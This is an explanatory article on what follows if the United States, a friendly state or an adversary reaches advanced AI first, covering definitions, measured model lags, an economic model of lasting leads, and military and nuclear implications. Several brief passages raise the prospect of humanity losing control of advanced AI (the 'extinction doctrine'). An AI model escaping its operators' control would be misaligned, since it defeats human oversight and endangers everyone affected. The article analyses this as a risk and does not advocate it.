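# What follows if the United States, a friendly state or an adversary reaches advanced AI first

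## What it means to reach advanced AI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them. Companies in the United States and China aim to build one or both, and security and foreign policy researchers now study what would happen between states if one country got there first. The answer depends on how large the lead is, how long it lasts, and whether it belongs to the United States, a friendly state or an adversary.

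A first-mover advantage is anything a state gains by reaching advanced AI first, however long the gain lasts. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how close a typical first-mover advantage would come to a decisive one.

As of late 2026, some researchers think AI has already reached human level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a *Nature* article from the same year whose title calls the evidence for this "clear". It also notes that coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, now play a crucial role in AI engineering, which may be the early stage of a loop in which AI builds better AI. Chinese companies are releasing increasingly capable open-weight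 models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), while the most innovative American laboratories favour closed ones, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) observed in September. President Trump proclaims, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In May he and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026).

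### What counts as AGI

Writers on AGI agree that it should be measured against people, but they agree on little else. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) collects the competing definitions. OpenAI's requires a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, covers all or almost all cognitive tasks, so a system that does no physical work could qualify. Other thresholds are based on a system's effects instead of its abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent growth in world output among them.

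These thresholds could lie years apart. Negele and colleagues put them in a plausible order: AI first matches human experts at AI research, then scientists at everything in science except handling the equipment, then office workers at cognitive work in general, and finally everyone at all work, including physical work. Two countries could each be "first" by different thresholds. A state with the best software might be first to match experts at AI research, while a rival with better robots might be first to match people at all work.

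*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a single score for judging whether an AI system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models have since been superseded, but their scores show how a single figure can hide uneven abilities, since they did well on knowledge but had critical deficits in storing long-term memories.

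Definitions of superintelligence are fewer and vaguer. Rendall and colleagues suggest a superintelligent system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, which conveys the idea but gives no way to tell whether a particular system qualifies.

### Why "first" is hard to date

AI is much better at some tasks than others, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". In late 2025, Negele and colleagues cited AI that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and AI that could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes how to profile a system across ten mental faculties, comparing it with a sample of people on each. A system might fall below the human median on one or more faculties, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Suppose one country's system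 beats the median on all ten, while its rival's reaches the 99th percentile on eight and falls below the median on two. The rival may well have the more useful system, even though the first country has AGI by a reasonable test.

The most popular kind of definition requires superior performance on "most" tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this specifies no set of tests, no rule for adding up the results and no pass mark. Whoever claims to have built AGI has to supply them, and so chooses the tasks. A company seeking investors has a reason to choose easy tasks, while a government that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to choose hard ones and deny that it has built AGI.

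Outsiders may not know about the best AI system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model OpenAI had not disclosed came second in the world finals of a programming contest in 2025. Public releases can also mislead. When GPT-5 disappointed commentators, some declared that progress had stalled, but Negele and colleagues think the release may have been meant mainly to give free users better tools, not to extend what the most demanding users could do. Intelligence agencies cannot count AI as they count missiles and aircraft, and Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. So a state could be first for months without its rivals knowing, or its rivals could wrongly believe that it was first and act on that belief.

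RAND, an American research organisation that has studied the subject since December 2023, does not assume that anyone will notice when advanced AI arrives. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, refer to an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold". In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI and argues that getting through it faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

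The vagueness has practical effects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run over several sessions, in which participants had to advise the American government just after the development of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined the technology. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. The scenario was invented, but real officials would face the same unclear term with less time to argue about it.

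CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both powers are pursuing it, one is close to reaching it, one alone has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually and its arrival can't be observed. A more useful date may be the day a state can do something important with AI that its rivals can neither match nor block. That date can fall well after the first claim of AGI, because a system must perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives before it adds to anyone's power.

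### The actors and the four cases

Companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons to speak of a state being first. First, a government can buy what it needs from companies that remain independent, as it already buys many of its weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, government and companies may grow closer. Third, even if they do not, foreign governments may believe that they have, and that belief alone would be enough to shape how a rival behaves. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

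Most countries would neither build nor control AGI. Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access and on what terms. Some takers would depend on the leading state for growth, while others would fear for their survival.

Four cases follow from this.

- The United States is first. Most of the American literature starts here, because the country has several advantages in AI development and a small lead might compound.
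- A friendly state is first, alone or in a coalition of democracies. Ownership complicates this case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, so both governments could claim some authority over what it builds.
- An adversary is first. The word usually means China. CNAS takes the possibility seriously enough to advise Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if that happens.
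- Two or more states arrive at nearly the same time. Parity sounds safer than dominance, but Bill Drexel, in a report for CNAS (2025), argued that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous, because the two superpowers would probably race each other to the bottom on norms.

The line between the last case and the others depends on how fast AI improves. A two-month gap is a tie if progress is slow, but if progress is fast enough, that gap could separate a human-level system from one far above human level.

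The labels "friendly" and "adversary" reflect Washington's point of view. From Beijing's, the United States is the adversary, and the outcome to fear is that it reaches advanced AI first. It is also unclear whether China is in the same race. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

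### How the question took shape

The central term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom and makes the definition more specific by requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Patell and Guest add that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, and they doubt that any state could manage it.

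Bostrom's readers disagreed about the idea from the start. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the relevant chapter, one participant gave the example of the United States just after the Manhattan Project. It had a few atomic bombs when no rival had any, and might have dominated the world if it had attacked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace observed that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to do the same. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

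Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a national strategy on the assumption of very fast change in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay published in June 2024 as part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Even a short lead in AI would then produce a much longer lead in weapons. He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be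 just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, and that a few months might be enough if the takeoff is rapid enough.

He does not expect the United States to win by default. China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster and steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. He thinks a dictatorship that won could last forever, because robotic soldiers and police do not rebel. He prefers democracies because they can correct their errors, and says he does not know what the right values are. The size of the lead also matters to him for safety, because democracies that were two years ahead could stop for six months during the most dangerous stretch, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once American victory was clear, Washington would offer China a deal: no interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return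 for a regime that stops the technology from spreading.

The weak point in the argument is the step from better AI to better weapons. The Gulf War shows what happens when one army already has superior equipment in the field, but not how fast a state could design, test and manufacture such equipment, even with very capable AI. The plan for a deal also has a problem, because it requires China to wait until it has visibly lost, while the same essay predicts tremendous incentives to strike first.

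*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only under certain conditions, one of which is that it undermines a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leader would not necessarily gain such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress may be too continuous for any single step to be decisive, and that a competent rival who can steal a model can always catch up. By December 2025, proposals ranged from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military preemption against anyone who tried to build it, according to a CNAS commentary (2025) that recommended humility.

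RAND and CNAS have since moved the debate towards how states behave. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of games about the aftermath of AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model American and Chinese choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because the expectation drives an all-out race whether or not the advantage exists. CNAS concluded in August 2026 that success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either power. It calls its method informed speculation, a description that also fits most other work on the subject, including Aschenbrenner's.

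People who read the same evidence reach opposite conclusions, largely because they start from different beliefs about the technology. Amadori and colleagues sort these beliefs into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence can control it and will use it to overpower everyone else, so who wins is nearly all that matters. Under the extinction doctrine, progress is also rapid, but humanity loses control of the system, so it hardly matters who built it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the basic rules of economics and geopolitics, and being first is worth about as much as a lead in any other important industry. Some people's views do not fit a single doctrine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants democracies to turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage, and has also put the chance of a catastrophe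 on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent.

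## Whether the first state would stay ahead

Under the dominance doctrine, the first state pulls away from its rivals, while under the replacement doctrine they catch up, as latecomers did with earlier technologies. A lead grows if being ahead makes the next advance easier, and it shrinks if rivals can copy advances faster than the leader makes new ones. Both effects are present in 2026, and the dispute is over which will be stronger.

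### How large the lead is now

Researchers usually measure the lead by comparing when different models reached the same test score. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been American. In data that run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Newer figures mostly concern open-weight models, which are a fair stand-in for Chinese models because the best of them are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend partly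 on timing, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until its maker releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model ranked second in the world on a different index in October, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap also varies with the kind of test. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*,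 an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

All of these comparisons use released models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real American lead could be longer than the public one. It could also be shorter if Chinese companies are also holding back unreleased models.

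### How rivals catch up

Sytsma explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Many Chinese companies are in roughly that position. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

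The simplest way to catch up is to copy the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. But even a company that understood an advance on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models.

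Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, which can help either the leader or its rivals. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company. But young researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at China's DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI doubts that imitation and staff moves together come close to offsetting a tenfold gap in computing power.

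Training on a rival's outputs probably helps more. In this practice, usually called distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The newsletter Interconnects disputes how much China depends on distillation, arguing that it contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026. If that is right, Washington would gain less than it hopes by cutting Chinese companies off from American models. A leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue that model would have earned.

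Stealing model weights, the trained parameters, is the fastest way to catch up. A thief skips both the research and the training run, and could close the gap in technology overnight. But the weights don't come with the chips needed to run millions of copies, or with the people and experiments that will produce the next model. A single theft may be enough for years if progress is slow, but the thief has to keep stealing to keep up if progress is very fast.

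Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as theft, except that it is lawful and everyone benefits at once, including the publisher's rivals. Because the leading American companies keep their best models closed, more knowledge currently flows through published weights from China to the United States than the other way.

### What lets a leader pull away

The leader's greatest advantage may be AI that does AI research. The best evidence comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic in 2026. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,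 in which AI builds better AI). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

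AI is still much better at some parts of research than others. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and an update in November 2026 found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But reinforcement learning, the training method that has driven gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where a computer cannot check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes this kind of judgment. If AI doesn't acquire it, human researchers will limit how fast AI can speed up its own development.

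A leader can also learn from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such feedback from people who run it on their own machines.

Revenue pays for chips, which let a company do more research and serve more customers. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A shortage of chips can hold back even a successful company. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It then planned to publish the weights so that other organisations could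 run the model on their own hardware. Publishing the weights spreads the model, but much of the income from running it goes to others.

### Sytsma's model of a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) combines these forces in a mathematical model for RAND to find out which are stronger. A decisive economic advantage is a lead in wealth that economic feedback widens until rivals can no longer catch up. Sytsma leaves open whether that wealth would bring military or political dominance.

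The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology (T), how good each side's AI is
- deployment (D), how much work each side's AI does in its economy
- hardware (H), the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- capital (K), all other productive equipment and buildings.

Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means parity and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The income gap, Y, combines them:

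Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

At the start the leader enjoys a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages such as better laboratories push up T, D and H. The push then fades, and what happens next depends on how the gaps affect each other. In simplified notation, the yearly changes are:

- change in T = a × T + β × D
- change in D = b × D + ρ × T
- change in H = c × H + μ × Y

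The numbers a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative value means the gap fades as the follower copies and invests. With a at −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive value of a means better AI speeds up the leader's AI research enough to widen the gap by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other three numbers link the gaps. β is how much the leader's AI improves through use, ρ is how much use increases as AI improves, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

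If the amount of AI the leader wants to run (D) rises above what its chips allow (H), a penalty slows deployment. H then replaces D in the first equation, because a model learns only from work it actually does.

Suppose there are enough chips and investment responds quickly. A lead then shrinks if two conditions hold:

a + b < 0 and a × b > β × ρ

The first state's lead disappears over time if two conditions hold. The gaps in technology and use must, on balance, fade when left alone, and this fading must outweigh the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. Neither condition depends on the size of the original lead, so a small lead can grow without limit and a large one can disappear.

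For example, suppose a and b are both −0.2 and the leader starts with T and D at 0.2 each. Quick investment makes K equal to T + D, so Y is 0.4 and the leader is about 49 per cent richer.

In the first case, β and ρ are both 0.1. The lead should shrink, because a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is only 0.01. At first, imitation narrows the technology gap by 0.04 a year, while use widens it by 0.02. After ten years the leader is about 16 per cent richer.

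If β and ρ are both raised to 0.3, β × ρ is 0.09. Imitation still removes 0.04 a year at the outset, but use now adds 0.06. The leader is about three times as rich as the follower after ten years and about 19 times as rich after 20. The follower copies equally well in both versions, but the leader gains more from using its AI in this one.

The full model has four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds.

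| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The loop between technology and deployment decides whether the lead grows, as in the example. | The lead can grow if income buys hardware fast enough, which happens when β × μ > a × (c + μ). |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same conditions apply, but the income gap takes longer to open. | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can still reinforce each other, with delays at each step. |

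A hardware shortage can protect the leader's position if the leader is richer and can buy more of what is scarce, even though the shortage also stops it from using its AI everywhere. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but when hardware is plentiful, it does not make a growing lead shrink.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He picks out the extreme results with a threshold called DEA-100, which requires a self-reinforcing lead that makes the leader 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. To reach that gap from parity, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A leader that was 100 times as rich and spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's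 entire output over ten years. Lowering the threshold to a 50-fold gap would add only about one percentage point to the share of runs that qualify.

The leader reached DEA-100 in 2,024 runs, or 51 per cent. The economies were heading back to parity in about 21 per cent. In the rest, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

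A longer head start made the outcome more extreme. The share of runs that reached DEA-100 rose from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a 24-month head start and quick investment. The lead faded in about 20 per cent of runs throughout, so the length of the head start had little influence on whether a lead would last.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could save itself by adopting either of two policies once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial", the more effective policy, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely third countries adopt the leader's AI.

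| What drives the lead | Runs reaching DEA-100 | Average time to reach it | Avoided by late denial (medium strength) | Avoided by late denial (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | 1,942 | About 10 years | 6% | 12% |
| Reinvestment in hardware, or learning from use | 82 | Longer | 68% | 93% |

Containment did much worse, avoiding under 1 per cent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and at most 19 per cent of the others. Strong denial avoided about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases if the follower began before the gap had grown far, but this share dropped quickly with delay. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. The measures resemble those the United States uses against China, which work because Washington and its partners control technology that China needs. A follower would similarly have to control technology that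 the leader needs.

The 51 per cent should not be read as a probability, because it depends mostly on the range Sytsma chose for a single parameter, *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached DEA-100, compared with only about 5 per cent of the others.

The upper end of that range is a rough estimate. AI software currently improves at a rate equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He also assumes that half of the improvement matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied the rest. These assumptions give a value of about 0.5. But this is an estimate of how much the gap would grow each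 year, whereas *a* in the model multiplies an existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Sytsma makes other assumptions that favour a lasting lead. One is that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so a shortage of workers never slows the leader down. When Sytsma relaxes this, a decisive advantage remains possible, but extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. Sytsma also assumes that the speed of copying stays constant. A follower might copy faster as the gap widens and there is more to gain, and Sytsma notes that the gap could then become very large but stay finite, instead of growing endlessly. Sytsma further assumes that the two economies do not trade goods or services and that the follower cannot form alliances. Finally, Sytsma assumes that every AI system does what its operators intend.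 If the leader lost control of its AI, as proponents of the extinction doctrine predict, its economic lead would be worth little.

The model is most useful for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who expects a lasting lead without an intelligence explosion has to believe that AI improves greatly through use, or that income turns into hardware very quickly. Sytsma admits that there is no empirical precedent for how much AI improves through use, and his estimates range from no effect to an overwhelming one.

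### Why a few months could be trivial or decisive

Raschka's 93-day gap would matter little if AI advanced at a steady, moderate pace. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or 8 points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers notice such a difference, but it would hardly change the balance of power. By the estimates Sytsma uses, a data centre takes about 1 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory 2.5 to 6.5 years, so a three-month lead in software would end long before the leader could use it to build anything that large.

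If the pace of progress doubled, three months would bring as much progress as six months did before. At ten times the old pace, three months would bring as much as two and a half years did. In the three months a follower needed for a training run to copy the leader's system, the leader would then advance by what used to take another two and a half years. The leader might also have used its system for something that takes effect at once, such as a cyberattack.

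A lag that stays constant in months can mean a widening gap in ability if progress speeds up. This may already be happening. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models rose only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled, according to METR. If both measurements are right, the gap in ability between the best closed and open models has grown by more than the lag in months suggests.

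METR's finding still doesn't show that the leading country will pull away, because it concerns only one company's speed. To pull away, the leader must speed up in a way the follower can't match. Chinese laboratories have models only a few months behind and can use them for research too. Their main handicap is having fewer chips. Even if both sides have the same model, a country with seven times the computing power can run far more copies of it as researchers. Epoch AI expects this advantage to become important within a few years and to widen the gap in capabilities, even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

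How much a successful imitator gains also depends on its computing power. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek narrowed the gap in technology, but not in deployment or infrastructure, when it nearly matched the best American models with far less computing power. China could match every American model within weeks and still fall behind economically if it lacked the chips to use its own models widely. Sytsma advises governments to watch which country has the best model, but also how fast AI spreads through each economy, how much income goes back into hardware and how much models improve through use.

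## How a lead in AI becomes power over other states

In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster growth and production, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects. Each could increase or reduce a state's power. The military effects are the most disputed, because nuclear weapons have allowed even weak states to resist much stronger ones, and AI might change that.

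### Growth and production

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the leader's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work. The leader would first have to build the factories and power stations, and persuade companies and public agencies to reorganise around the new technology. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that intelligence can shorten this process much. In RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, he writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who have conflicting interests and hold information that others lack.

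Wealth gives a state leverage over countries that need its markets, loans or technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ties future economic power to AI chips, and the United States has far more of them than China.

Wealth has given states much less influence over rivals with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has little leverage over Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the faster one will be about ten times as large after ten years. That gap is smaller than the current one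 between the United States and Russia, so the leader could have no more control over a nuclear-armed rival than the United States has over Russia today.

### Influence over information

The leading state could try to persuade foreigners directly, or it could supply the AI systems through which they learn about the world. CNAS advises Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy. Supplying such systems brings influence only if other countries adopt them, and they may refuse if they distrust the supplier or can run a rival's open-weight model more cheaply.

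Direct persuasion has limits too. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfectly worded message could not convince soldiers, officials or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that an enemy's AGI had written a message might resist more stubbornly. Fearon also thinks it fanciful that AGI could get a large majority to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AGI to add to the division and general distrust that social media has already produced.

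Division would still weaken a rival, because people who trust nobody find it hard to act together. But small groups could also use AI to divide societies, and the leading state would be one of their targets.

A state can also use AI to understand its rivals better. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, treats this as one of three main ways AI affects national power, alongside military force and economic resources. But Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because too much depends on tiny events that nobody can observe. A general can also make an attack unpredictable by tossing a coin in private to choose its location.

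### Military power below the nuclear level

Cyberattack is the quickest military use of AI because it needs no new factories. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans in the field. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

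Weisiger agrees that this is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, but has not disabled Ukrainian society. An attacker also has no reliable way into a system that is air-gapped, or physically disconnected from outside networks.

If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work. Fearon thinks this might make them slightly less willing to start a war. The danger is greater if only one side has AGI. That side might be able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its opponent's command systems, which would greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a time.

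An early lead in AI could help a state seize territory. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI that improved targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once several states had AGI, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they would face more accurate fire.

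War would still be risky for a state with AGI. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the plan as the best option available, but it would still have been a gamble. Enemies also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine did when they responded to drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army relying on AGI would constantly have to replace its drones and sensors, and would be limited by how fast its factories could make them.

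Even a clear victory may not produce the political result the winner wanted. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose its preferences in either.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly" on power. A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat most countries and win many limited disputes with nuclear-armed ones. To gain a monopoly, it would also have to escape nuclear retaliation.

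### How a second strike protects a weaker state

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. States protect this ability by making their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States has bombers, as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone. As long as enough of these weapons would survive an attack, starting a nuclear war is suicidal.

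According to Fearon, a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government about to lose its capital will probably accept more risk than a rival that only wants to expand, even if the government's army is much weaker.

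Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, described three ways to take this protection away. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. It could also combine these methods.

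### The case that AI could defeat it

In Aschenbrenner's account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Rendall and colleagues write that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share the concern that AI could expose submarines and mobile launchers, or allow a missile defence that lets nothing through.

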